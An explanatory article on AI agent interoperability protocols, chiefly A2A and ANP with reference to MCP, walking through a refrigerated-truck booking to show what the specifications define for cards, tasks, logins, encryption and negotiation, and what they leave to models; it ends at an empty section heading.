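# Agent interoperability protocols: what A2A and ANP standardise, and how AI agents from different developers coordinate

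## Background: finding an agent, calling it and working with it

Agent interoperability protocols are published rules that AI agents from different developers use to find one another, send requests and return results. Google launched one, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. Another, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), comes from an open-source community that began work in 2024 and wants any agent on the open internet to be able to interact with any other. Both protocols specify how messages are sent and formatted. They offer much less guidance on how several agents should divide a job, hold one another to a plan and recover when part of it fails.

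### Agents, and why they need common rules

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, usually by calling tools such as a search engine, a calendar or a company database. A language model on its own only produces text. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers add to it: memory that lasts from one exchange to the next, a way of breaking a task into smaller ones, access to tools, and the means to act on outside systems. When a user asks an agent about Saturday's weather, the model chooses to query a weather service and writes its answer from the reply.

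Developers make these additions in different ways, using different models and frameworks (libraries of ready-made parts for building agents). Such agents are called heterogeneous, and by default they cannot hand work to each other. Engineers can write a connector for any particular pair. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), teams in supply chain and financial services were doing this from scratch for every new vendor.

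If n agents must all reach one another without a common protocol, they need a connector for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents need 45 connectors and 100 agents need 4,950. With a common protocol, each developer writes one implementation, for a total of n. Few businesses need to connect every pair, so most need fewer connectors than the formula gives. But companies do buy agents from several suppliers at once, and Rao Surapaneni, a vice-president at Google Cloud, told Axios in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) that A2A started from this hypothesis.

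Without a protocol, an agent could operate another company's website as a person would, or two agents could write to each other in ordinary language. Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, reject both approaches because they consider imitating a human user slow and error-prone, and free text expensive to process and too imprecise. Models have since become better at both, so the case for a protocol probably now rests more on cost and predictability than on whether the alternatives work at all.

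An agent is opaque when the agents that call it cannot see its model, memory, plans or tools. A2A's designers assumed from the start that agents would be opaque. According to Ghumare's (2026) guide for developers, *A2A v1.0*, the caller sees only "a card, a task ID, and the states it passes through". The card is a file describing the agent, and the states are labels such as "working" or "completed". Opacity lets a vendor sell an agent's services without publishing how the agent works, but it also prevents the caller from checking whether the agent's plan clashes with somebody else's.

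A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. When a traveller's agent books a room through a hotel's agent, the traveller is one agent's principal and the hotel is the other's. Both agents may be honest and competent and still seek different prices. Agents inside one company usually share a principal, and an engineer with access to both can resolve a conflict between them, but often nobody has that access when the agents belong to different companies.

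### Discovery, invocation and coordination

Discovery means finding an agent and reading the description of what it can do. *A2A and MCP*, from the A2A project's documentation, gives the example of a car repair shop staffed by agents. Before a mechanic agent can order a spare part, it has to find a supplier's agent and read the file that lists that agent's skills, address and login requirements.

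Invocation means sending an agent a request in a form it accepts and receiving its status and results. For example, the mechanic agent asks the supplier's agent whether a certain part for a 2018 Toyota Camry is in stock, and gets an answer. Both agents need to parse each other's messages and match the reply to the question, but neither needs to know about the rest of the repair.

Task-oriented coordination means deciding, for one task, who does what, in what order, on what terms, and what happens when a part fails. The A2A documentation mentions the example of a trip, where a planning agent works with separate agents for flights, hotels and activities. Suppose the hotel agent has already taken a non-refundable payment when the flight agent reports that the last seat has gone. Even if every message was well formed and every agent replied on time, somebody still has to choose between a later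 flight, a cancelled room and a call to the traveller, and somebody has to bear the cost. A rule that no agent takes payment until all three have confirmed would have prevented this, but only if all three had accepted the rule beforehand and meant the same thing by "confirmed".

Delegation means handing part of a task to another agent along with the authority needed to do it. It involves both calling an agent and working with it. An invocation is enough to pass on the request, but it does not by itself establish whether the hotel agent may charge the traveller's card, or up to what sum.

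Writing on agent interoperability often does not distinguish between finding an agent, calling it and working with it. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh et al., 2025) defines interoperability as the ability of agents to discover capabilities, exchange context and "coordinate actions seamlessly". Google's launch post, *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha et al., 2025), also promised that agents would coordinate actions across a company's applications. If coordination means only that agents can exchange messages about a plan, a messaging protocol provides it. Coordination requires much more if it means a settled division of work, with known consequences when a participant drops out.

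### The main protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, which Anthropic released in November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes working without tools: the model suggests steps, and the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email. Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and the AI application calls them. In the version published on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026), each call is a self-contained request. It contains the tool's name, the arguments (such as the search term "otters"), the protocol version and the caller's identity. If the tool needs confirmation partway through, the server returns a request for input and the application repeats the call with the answer attached. In December 2025 Anthropic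 gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Anthropic co-founded the fund with Block and OpenAI (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*).

A2A lets one agent (the client) formulate a task and delegate it to another (the remote agent). In the hiring example from Google's launch post, a manager's agent gets candidates from specialised agents and then arranges interviews, and another agent later helps with background checks. Such work can take days and several rounds of questions, so A2A tracks it as a task with an identifier and a state, whereas a tool call typically ends with one reply. A2A and MCP still overlap. A2A's documentation allows an agent to offer some of its skills in the manner of MCP tools, and MCP now has an optional extension for long-running tasks. Ghumare notes that,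 in practice, an agent that receives work over A2A will call MCP servers to get it done.

Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as fellow founding members. The first stable specification, version 1.0, followed in March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, alongside MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), which announced the move, describes MCP as the vertical layer between an agent and its tools and A2A as the "horizontal orchestration layer" between agents. The functions it lists for that layer are publishing a card, negotiating formats and delegating tasks, a narrower set than "orchestration" suggests, since the word usually means directing the work of several agents.

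IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) had much the same purpose as A2A. IBM Research launched it in March 2025 to run BeeAI, its open-source agent platform, and gave both to the Linux Foundation that month. A2A appeared a few weeks later. On 29 August 2025, Blair and Segal (2025) announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that ACP would merge into A2A and that its team would wind down active development. Kate Blair, who had overseen ACP at IBM, joined A2A's steering committee. In older papers, "ACP" can also refer to Cisco's Agent Connect Protocol. Some advice in those papers is now out of date. Ehtesham and colleagues recommended adopting MCP, ACP, A2A and ANP in that order, but ACP ceased to be a separate option within the year.

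ANP is for agents that meet on the open internet with no prior relationship. A white paper from a community group at the W3C, the web standards consortium, illustrates the problem with a travel booking. Under OAuth, a common login scheme, the traveller's platform must register in advance with each travel service, or all of them must trust the same identity provider. ANP instead uses decentralised identifiers, each of which resolves to a document of public keys. A platform can check a stranger's signature by fetching this document from the stranger's web domain. *AWiki* (Chang, 2026), a presentation by the project's initiator, sketches a longer chain in which a customer, a hotel, its toiletries supplier and a raw materials supplier deal with and pay one another through agents.

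Unlike A2A, ANP remains with its own open-source community. Its link to a standards body is the W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group, which Gaowei Chang proposed in May 2025 and now co-chairs. Anyone with a W3C account can join the group without being a W3C member.

### The question, and what can count as evidence

Is agreeing on how to find and call one another enough for agents with different developers and different principals to work together safely? If not, who should provide what is missing?

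Chang and colleagues expect that agents given a standard protocol will negotiate in natural language, clarify one another's needs and form working relationships as the task requires. This is plausible, since people organise a great deal of joint work over the telephone in a common language. But they also rely on contract law, job titles and long habit, and two agents whose developers have never met may share none of these.

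The protocols' own backers have left room for additions. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) names delegated authority, governance policy, security and reputation among the topics for further standards to complement A2A. Yang and colleagues include interaction within groups of agents among the features the next generation of protocols should have. So the dispute is mostly about how much the missing parts matter and where they belong. They could go into the core protocol, an optional extension or a separate layer above it, or be left to the platforms that run the agents, contracts between companies, or the models.

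Specifications, coordination theory and published designs support different kinds of claims. A specification establishes what conforming software must do. Where it has no rule, two products may behave differently, though both may work well. Specifications also change quickly. Ghumare warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields, so any claim about A2A needs to state the version. The theory of agent coordination, which is decades older than language models, can identify what any group of agents has to settle and the assumptions under which a method works. But an assumption such as honest reporting may fail between rival firms. A published design shows that someone can describe a missing piece, but not that it helps or that anyone will adopt it.

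Experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, because a researcher can change the protocol while keeping the models and tasks fixed. But their results can become outdated. A failure caused by a model's poor planning in 2025 may not recur with a model from late 2026, though one caused by missing authority or conflicting interests is less likely to disappear. Deployments show what companies trust agents to do, but most public accounts come from vendors, who report numbers of supporters more readily than failures.

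Some of the technical literature also comes from people with an interest in the protocols. Chang co-wrote the survey by Yang and colleagues and co-chairs the W3C group whose white paper compares ANP with rival protocols. Ghumare's guide appears on the website of the foundation that hosts A2A. These ties are a reason to look for other evidence on whether the protocols are enough, though they don't make the descriptions of the protocols unreliable.

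## What the A2A specification defines

In November 2026 the stable release of A2A was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate. Agents compare only the first two numbers of a version, so software written for 1.0 also works with 1.0.1.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has three layers. A data model defines objects such as tasks and messages. A set of operations defines what a client can ask a remote agent to do, such as accept a message or cancel a task. Bindings map each operation onto a particular way of sending data over the internet. The authoritative definition of the objects is a single file written in Protocol Buffers, a language for describing data structures. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents that file field by field. The specification gives the rules of behaviour in prose, using "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options.

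Suppose a food company's assistant has to book a refrigerated truck, and a carrier has an agent that takes bookings. The two companies built their agents separately and have never tested them together.

### The Agent Card

The assistant first needs the carrier's Agent Card, which every A2A agent must make available. Its standard location is `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's web domain. IANA's *Well-Known URIs* (2010), the regularly updated official registry of such paths, has included this one since August 2025, with the Linux Foundation in control of changes. A client can use the path only if it already knows the domain. Otherwise, it can search a catalogue of agents, or an engineer can enter the address by hand. In June 2025, A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* noted that A2A had no standard programming interface for such catalogues, and version 1.0 did not add one.

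Shortened, and with its addresses left blank, the carrier's card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Carrier Booking Agent",
  "description": "Books road freight, including chilled and frozen loads.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "…", "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"},
    {"url": "…", "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "0.3"}
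  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "pushNotifications": true},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "carrierToken": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "book-refrigerated",
      "name": "Book a refrigerated truck",
      "description": "Books a temperature-controlled truck for a route and date.",
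      "tags": ["freight", "refrigerated"]
    }
  ]
}
```

`supportedInterfaces` lists the addresses where the agent accepts requests, in the carrier's order of preference. The client uses the first address whose transport it supports. `capabilities` lists optional features. This carrier does not offer streaming, so a client that tries it gets an error.

A skill has an identifier, a name, a description and tags, and can also include example requests and accepted formats. Google Cloud calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". The card has no standard place to state that a booking needs a temperature range, and a request has no dedicated field for choosing a skill. The assistant's model uses the description to judge whether this carrier is suitable, and the carrier's model then interprets the request. An MCP tool call is much more rigid because it specifies the tool's name and arguments.

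An agent can also keep a fuller card for clients that have logged in. It might show regular customers extra skills or their usage limits. A client that fetches this card should use it in place of the public one.

### Messages, tasks and artifacts

A message has an identifier, a role and one or more parts. The role is `ROLE_USER` when the client sends the message and `ROLE_AGENT` when the remote agent does, so the assistant counts as the "user" even though it is also an AI agent. Each part contains only one type of content, either text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data in JSON. A part can also have a label for its format, such as `application/json` or `image/png`.

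The remote agent can reply with a single message or open a task. According to *Life of a Task*, a guide from the A2A project, messages are for immediate, self-contained exchanges. The agent could answer a question about the carrier's opening hours with a message, while a booking would usually become a task. The remote agent chooses which to use, so the client has to be ready for either.

A task has a current status and an identifier generated by the remote agent. It may also have a message history and a set of outputs, called artifacts. A context identifier groups related tasks, such as the trip to Lyon and the return journey.

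Agents should put outputs in artifacts and use messages for instructions, questions and progress reports. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in the history, and a client that loses its connection may miss some. So if the carrier's agent promises in a progress report that the company can change the date for free, that promise may be missing from the task's history the next day. The assistant would do better to ask for it in the booking document.

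### The states of a task

| State | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | active | the agent has acknowledged the task |
| `WORKING` | active | the agent is processing it |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | interrupted | the agent needs more information |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | interrupted | the agent needs a login or an approval |
| `COMPLETED` | terminal | the task finished successfully |
| `FAILED` | terminal | the task finished with an error |
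| `CANCELED` | terminal | the task stopped before completion |
| `REJECTED` | terminal | the agent declined the task |

In actual messages each name begins with `TASK_STATE_`. There is also a ninth value, `UNSPECIFIED`, for a task whose state is unknown.

A task that reaches a terminal state cannot leave it. A client that sends a message to a finished task, or tries to subscribe to its updates, gets an `UnsupportedOperationError`. If it tries to cancel the task, it gets a `TaskNotCancelableError`. To change a completed booking, the assistant has to open a new task in the same context and refer to the old one by its identifier. If it gives a task identifier that does not exist, the agent returns a `TaskNotFoundError`. The agent should return the same error for a task that belongs to another client, so that outsiders cannot find out which tasks exist.

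A2A does not list every permitted transition between the other states. A task can start in `INPUT_REQUIRED`, return to it several times, or end in `REJECTED` after hours of work if the agent decides it cannot or will not finish. Client software must therefore handle states in almost any order.

A client can ask an agent to cancel a task, but the agent may be unable to do so. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum about testing compatibility, uses a sample agent whose cancel function only reports that it does not support cancelling. A task marked `CANCELED` has stopped, but if the carrier had already reserved a truck, the state alone does not show whether the carrier released the truck.

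### The booking, step by step

The assistant has read the card and obtained an access token from the carrier. It sends this to the carrier's first address, with a header stating that it uses version 1.0:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Please book a refrigerated truck for 12 pallets of yoghurt, Rotterdam to Lyon, collection on 14 December before 10:00. Our limit is 2,400 euros."}
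    ]
  },
  "configuration": {"acceptedOutputModes": ["application/json"]}
}
```

A2A specifies the structure around the text and how the assistant requests a reply in JSON. The assistant's model selected the carrier, wrote the sentence and included the budget, which a human buyer might have withheld. A2A has no field for a budget and no rule about disclosing one.

The carrier's agent opens a task and finds that something is missing:

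```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-81",
    "contextId": "ctx-7",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m-2",
        "taskId": "task-81",
        "contextId": "ctx-7",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [
          {"text": "What temperature range must the load stay within?"}
        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The carrier's agent used the state and identifiers that A2A defines, but the protocol did not determine its decision to ask. Another carrier's agent might have assumed 4°C for yoghurt and gone ahead, and it would also have conformed to A2A.

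By default, the assistant's first call stays open until the task finishes or needs something, so this question arrives as the reply to the original request. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* was inconsistent on this point in mid-2026, since another passage required the same operation to return immediately. A client can avoid the problem by stating which behaviour it wants, as the assistant does in its next message:

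```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-3",
    "taskId": "task-81",
    "contextId": "ctx-7",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "data": {"minCelsius": 2, "maxCelsius": 6},
        "mediaType": "application/json"
      }
    ]
  },
  "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}
}
```

The task identifier connects the answer to the question, and the agent must reject the message if the context identifier belongs to a different task. The assistant chose everything inside `data`. A2A defines no terms for temperatures, so the carrier's model has to infer that `minCelsius` is the lower limit. The carrier also can't see whether the assistant looked up the figures in a product database, asked a warehouse manager or guessed.

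The carrier's agent confirms that the task is now in `WORKING`. The assistant asks for the task's status from time to time, and eventually receives this:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-81",
    "contextId": "ctx-7",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED",
      "timestamp": "2026-12-07T09:42:10.000Z"
    },
    "artifacts": [
      {
        "artifactId": "booking-1",
        "name": "Booking confirmation",
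        "parts": [
          {
            "data": {
              "reference": "RT-5520",
              "priceEUR": 2310,
              "collection": "14 December, 08:30",
              "minCelsius": 2,
              "maxCelsius": 6
            },
            "mediaType": "application/json"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

A2A standardises the artifact's outer fields and the format of the timestamp, which must be in universal time. That rule does not apply to the carrier's own data, which includes the collection time, and the collection time has no time zone. The carrier's agent also decided on its own that the task counted as completed. The assistant's model still has to check that the booking matches the request.

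Suppose the connection had failed just after the assistant sent its first message. The assistant could not determine whether the carrier had received it. Agents may use the message identifier to recognise a duplicate, but A2A does not require this, so resending the message could book two trucks. It is safer to call `ListTasks`, which returns the tasks this client is allowed to see, with the most recently updated first. If the booking is listed, the assistant can continue with it.

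### Following a long task

With polling, as in the booking, the client repeatedly requests the current state of a task. Every A2A agent has to support it. It is simple, but the client receives updates late and many of its requests return nothing new.

With streaming, the client keeps a connection open and the agent sends each change as it happens. The agent must send events in the order they occurred, and all clients watching a task must receive the same events. A client that loses its connection can subscribe again while the task is still running. It first receives the task's current state, but it may have missed progress messages while disconnected. The 1.0 text gives slightly different rules for when a stream ends. Under the general rule it closes at a terminal state, while under the rule for the HTTP transport it also closes at an interrupted state.

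With webhooks, the client gives the agent a web address and a credential, and the agent posts updates there. This suits tasks that take days, because neither side has to hold a connection open. The agent must try to deliver each update at least once to each webhook, but it may give up after repeated failures and may send the same update twice. If the company's server were down when the agent tried to send an update, the assistant might never receive the update about its truck, so it still makes sense to poll occasionally. Agents should refuse webhook addresses inside private networks, since a client could otherwise use the agent to reach machines that the client cannot reach directly.

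### Transports, versions and the move from 0.3

A2A has three standard transports. JSON-RPC is a convention for calling named functions with JSON messages, gRPC also calls named functions but uses a compact binary format, and HTTP+JSON uses ordinary web requests. The operation for sending a message is called `SendMessage` in JSON-RPC and gRPC, and is a request to the path `/message:send` in HTTP+JSON. Errors also have equivalents in each transport. For example, `TaskNotFoundError` is code -32001 in JSON-RPC, `NOT_FOUND` in gRPC and 404 in HTTP+JSON.

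An agent that offers more than one transport must provide the same functions through each. But an agent doesn't have to offer all three, so two conforming products may have no transport in common. In that case, the connection fails, according to Ghumare's guide on the Agentic AI Foundation website. Developers can also define their own transports, for example over WebSocket, as long as these support all the core operations.

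Each interface on a card has its own protocol version, so the carrier can serve old and new clients side by side. A 1.0 client must state its protocol version with every request, and an agent that does not support that version on the interface returns a `VersionNotSupportedError`. If the client omits the version, the agent must assume 0.3. The guide lists this among the details that "cost people a day each", because a developer might reasonably expect a missing version to mean the latest one.

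The changes from version 0.3 to 1.0 break older clients. The table lists the main changes, most of which also appear in a comparison from the Agentic AI Foundation.

| Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| one main address on the card | an ordered list, each entry with its own version |
| `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| `completed` | `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` |
| `{"kind": "text", "text": "Hello"}` | `{"text": "Hello"}` |
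| support for a fuller card stated at the top level of the card | the same setting inside `capabilities` |

Most of these changes are to spelling and layout. Two maintainers who spoke at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026) said that 1.0 was deliberately meant to mature the protocol rather than reinvent it. The additions they listed include up-to-date login methods and the ability to host many customers' agents at one address, but none gives agents a new way to agree on how to divide or carry out a job. They also said that the official libraries remain compatible with 0.3, so many developers will not have to handle both formats themselves.

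### Logins, approvals and signed cards

A2A relies on the login methods that companies already use for web services. A card can require an API key (a secret string), a standard HTTP login such as an access token, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. The client obtains its credentials outside A2A and attaches them to every request, and the agent must check them every time. The agent's own policy determines what a client may do after logging in. The carrier's agent can establish that it is dealing with the food company's assistant, but A2A has no standard way to establish whether the company has allowed that assistant to spend 2,310 euros.

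The `AUTH_REQUIRED` state covers permissions that an agent discovers it needs partway through a task. Suppose the carrier wants a human to approve a non-refundable deposit. Its agent moves the task into this state and sends a message explaining what it needs. The assistant can ask a manager, who might give approval through the carrier's website. If the assistant is working on a task for another agent, it can put that task into `AUTH_REQUIRED` too and pass the request up, so a chain of several agents may be waiting for one person.

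Passwords and tokens should normally go straight to the agent that needs them, over a separate secure channel. If they were passed back down the chain in ordinary A2A messages, every agent on the way could read them. The assistant may therefore not notice when approval arrives. The carrier's agent can resume work at once without waiting for another message, so the assistant has to keep following the task.

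Cards can carry a digital signature, which is useful when a client gets a card from a catalogue rather than from the agent's own domain. The signer removes the signature field and certain default values, puts the remaining JSON into a canonical form (a fixed order and layout, so that the same content always gives the same bytes) and signs the result with a private key. The client prepares the card it received in the same way and checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if even one word in a skill description has changed.

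Signing a card is optional, and verifying at least one signature before trusting a card is recommended but not required. A valid signature shows who vouched for the card's contents, but a carrier could still sign a card that advertises trucks it does not have. The client also needs to know which keys to trust. The signature may include a link to the public key, but an impostor could link to its own key. Theory Delta, a field guide for developers, points out that A2A does not define where trust in the keys should come from.

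The maintainers present signed cards as new in version 1.0, but Theory Delta dates the signatures to 0.3. Both may be right, since the exact signing procedure is probably newer than the signatures themselves. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists the canonical JSON standard among those the new version draws on.

### Extensions

An extension is an optional addition to A2A that anyone can define. Its unique name is a web address, and an agent that supports the extension lists that name on its card. To use the extension, a client puts the name in a request header and adds the extra data to the message under the same name. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives examples of one extension that adds the user's location to a restaurant search and another that attaches sources to a research summary.

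In the booking example, a group of carriers could publish an extension for chilled goods that defines the names and units for temperature limits. An assistant that supported the extension would have sent a temperature range from the start, and the carrier's model would not have had to interpret `minCelsius`.

An agent can make an extension compulsory, in which case it rejects requests from clients that do not declare support for it. The official Go library, documented on pkg.go.dev, has a separate error for this case. Clients can still use the agent if they do not support its optional extensions. A change that breaks compatibility requires a new name for the extension, and an agent must not silently fall back to an older version.

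Developers can use extensions to add almost any feature to A2A without the project's permission, and the extra data could even be a contract or a plan. But an extension works only between agents that have adopted it, and if an agent requires one, agents without it can't work with that agent. If every carrier defined its own extension, the food company would again have to write a connector for each supplier.

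### What follows from opacity

Much of A2A's design follows from the opacity of its agents. The assistant cannot inspect the carrier's agent or watch it work, so it relies on a card that describes the agent, a task state and occasional messages. The state `WORKING` can mean that the agent is comparing trucks, waiting for a dispatcher or stuck in a loop. The assistant can only request cancellation, since only the carrier's agent can determine whether it can still stop. The carrier's agent might also pass the job to a subcontractor, and the assistant would see the same task and identifier.

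Opacity is a weaker explanation for the loose description of skills. A company can hide how its software works and still publish exactly what input it needs, as web services have done for decades and as MCP tools do. A2A's designers did not require this, presumably because an agent that understands ordinary language can handle unplanned requests and ask for missing information, as the carrier's agent did. The drawback is that the assistant learned of the requirement only after it had sent the request.

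Nor does opacity rule out standard terms of business. Firms that know nothing of each other's internal workings sign standard contracts every day.

### What agents can negotiate

The word "negotiation" appears often in material about A2A, usually in a narrow technical sense. In Google's launch post, Surapaneni and colleagues applied it to content formats and to what the user's screen can display, such as video or web forms. Version 1.0's stated goals also include negotiating "interaction modalities", meaning text, files or structured data.

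An A2A agent publishes the formats, transports, protocol versions and extensions it supports, and the client chooses from them or gets an error. The client can list the output formats it accepts, and the agent should take these into account. A2A has no procedure for either side to make a counter-proposal on any of these options.

A client and an agent can discuss the agent's requests for missing input or authorisation. For example, a client may reply to an `AUTH_REQUIRED` task to "negotiate, correct, or reject" the agent's request. But the protocol fixes only the task's state and the message's outer structure, and leaves the words or data used in the negotiation to the models.

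Suppose the carrier's cheapest truck costs 2,550 euros, which is above the assistant's limit. The carrier's agent could put the task into `INPUT_REQUIRED` and write, "The lowest price for that date is 2,550 euros. Shall I book it?" This is a counter-offer, but it has the same state as the question about temperature. Two good language models would probably interpret each other's messages correctly and might well agree on a price. But A2A has no standard form for an offer, an acceptance, a deadline or a penalty. If the company's spending controls read only the standard fields, they cannot determine whether the carrier has made an offer, how long it stands or whether a "yes" is binding.

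A2A has no standard form for a shared plan either. If the truck needs a loading slot at a warehouse that morning, the assistant opens a second task with the warehouse's agent to book one. It can explain the connection to both agents in plain text, but it has no standard way to make one booking conditional on the other.

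## What the ANP specification defines

A2A standardises the outer form of a message but leaves its contents to the agents' models. ANP's designers also wanted two agents with no prior contact to be able to agree on the contents. Chang and colleagues divide the protocol into three layers. The identity layer covers logins and encryption, the meta-protocol layer lets two agents negotiate the format of their messages, and the application layer covers how agents describe themselves and find one another. Developers can use any of these parts without the rest.

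ANP's rules are spread across the white paper, the project's own specifications and a draft from the W3C community group. In June 2026, the draft's sections on identity, description and discovery were detailed, but its introduction, design goals and architecture overview were still marked "TODO". A community group can publish reports but not official W3C specifications, as Chang noted in a summary of the group's January 2026 meeting. *Agent Name System (ANS)* (Song and Yuan, 2026) uses the name "Agent Network Protocol" for an unrelated set of protocols with `agent://` addresses.

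### Logging in without an account

Suppose the food company's assistant needs to log in to the carrier's agent over ANP, and the two companies have never dealt with each other. The assistant has a decentralised identifier (DID), such as `did:wba:food.example:assistant`. In it, `wba` ("web-based agent") names the DID method, the set of rules for looking up the identifier, and the rest is a web domain and a name. The carrier can use the domain and name to work out the address `https://food.example/assistant/did.json`, where the food company publishes a document containing the assistant's public key. The assistant keeps the matching private key secret.

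Under the W3C draft, the login fits into the assistant's first web request:

1. The assistant writes a small JSON object with its identifier, the carrier's domain, the time and a nonce (a string it uses only once).
2. It puts the object into canonical form, computes a SHA-256 hash of it (a short fingerprint of the content) and signs the hash with its private key.
3. It sends the identifier, nonce, time, key name and signature in the request's `Authorization` header.
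4. The carrier's server rebuilds the same object, fetches the assistant's DID document and checks the signature with the public key it finds there.
5. If the signature is valid, the server can return an access token, which the assistant attaches to later requests instead of signing each one.

The header might look like this:

```
Authorization: DIDWba did="did:wba:food.example:assistant", nonce="abc123", timestamp="2026-12-07T09:30:00Z", verification_method="key-1", signature="…"
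```

Because the assistant's signature covers the carrier's domain, a dishonest carrier can't forward it to a bank and log in there as the assistant. The nonce and timestamp help the carrier reject a copy that someone resends later. The assistant checks the carrier's identity through the carrier's ordinary website certificate.

The carrier can still refuse a request with a valid signature. The draft specifies error code 401 for a failed signature and 403 for an agent whose identity is verified but which lacks permission. The carrier has to decide whether to take bookings from a party it doesn't know, and on what credit terms.

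"Decentralised" here means no central registry issues the identifiers. Chang and colleagues compare this to email, where each provider runs its own accounts and the providers exchange messages. So whoever controls `food.example` controls the assistant's identity, and an intruder on that web server could replace the public key. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *The did:webvh DID Method* describes a newer method with some protection against this, including signed updates with a verifiable history, optional witnesses who approve changes, and a way to move an identifier to another domain.

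ANP may come to support several identity methods. In July 2026 the W3C group discussed a proposal to accept did:webvh and did:web, the older method that did:wba builds on, alongside did:wba. According to Chang (2026), one participant suggested defining what any identifier must provide, so that systems without DIDs could take part. Chang (2026) also reported after the June meeting that the group was planning a way to integrate OAuth and OpenID Connect, which would let companies keep their existing login systems. But two ANP agents might then have no identity method in common, much as two A2A agents can lack a common transport.

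The draft and the software have also diverged. The project's library for the Rust programming language can sign requests using *HTTP Message Signatures*, a general internet standard by Backman, Richer and Sporny, while the June draft still described the header shown above. Chang (2026) lists the relation between the code and the draft as a main topic of the group's 15 July meeting.

### Encrypted messages

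Ordinary web encryption protects a message only as it travels between one machine and the next. If the carrier rents an address from a hosting platform that forwards its messages, the platform could read them. ANP's end-to-end encryption is meant to prevent this.

The white paper's scheme uses a standard method called ECDHE. Both agents start from the same public point G on an elliptic curve. The assistant picks a secret number a and sends aG, and the carrier picks a secret number b and sends bG. The assistant then computes a(bG) and the carrier computes b(aG). Both get the same point, abG, and derive the encryption key from it. The platform sees aG and bG but cannot feasibly work out abG. The agents also have to tie these temporary values to the keys in their DID documents. Otherwise, the platform could swap in its own values and read everything.

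Chang (2026) told the W3C group's mailing list in April that the project had designed an encrypted messaging protocol based on DIDs, with direct messages, group messages and file transfer. At the time, the project was building it into OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. AWiki, a product Chang presented that month, uses the protocol to let agents add contacts, create groups and send attachments.

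By August the Rust library supported both direct and group encryption, according to Docs.rs' *anp 0.9.1*. Other libraries were less complete. The first release of the library for Dart, a language for mobile apps, deliberately left out direct encryption, and the release notes in pub.dev's *anp 0.8.7* do not list it as a later addition.

To remove a group member, the Rust library prepares the change without putting it into effect, then either finalises it or abandons it if the messaging service rejects the change. The truck and loading slot bookings need a similar procedure, so that neither becomes final without the other, but the library applies it only to group membership. The library does not interpret the JSON inside a message, and its documentation leaves the meaning of "command, status, task, result" to the software that calls it.

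### Negotiating a protocol

A meta-protocol is a protocol that agents use to agree on another protocol. Chang and colleagues propose it as an alternative to free text and to hand-designed formats, which are slow to change. In the truck example, the negotiation would go roughly as follows.

The assistant sends the carrier a request in ordinary language to book refrigerated trucks. It lists the information it can supply and the result it expects, and suggests one or more protocols, such as JSON over HTTPS with certain fields. The carrier's model compares this with what the carrier can do. It can refuse, accept a suggested protocol or propose a different one, perhaps with required fields for the lowest and highest temperature. The two continue until they agree or give up.

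Each agent then generates code for its side of the agreed protocol and deploys it. The agents choose test data, run it through both programs and fix any errors. After that, the assistant can book trucks through the generated code without a model reading and writing each message. If the carrier later needs another field, the agents negotiate again.

The two sides would thus agree on what `minCelsius` means before the first real booking. This preparation is long, and according to the white paper, repeating it for every exchange would be far too expensive. Agents should therefore save, reuse and share the results. Chang and colleagues leave open how to reward an agent for publishing a format it has developed, and how agents should choose between competing formats. A dishonest agent could also try to steer its partner towards a less secure protocol.

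The meta-protocol layer is the least developed of the three. The white paper describes the negotiation steps in prose but defines no message fields for them. The W3C draft mentions the meta-protocol only in passing, and Docs.rs' *Crate anp* lists no module for negotiation.

### Agora and the communication trilemma

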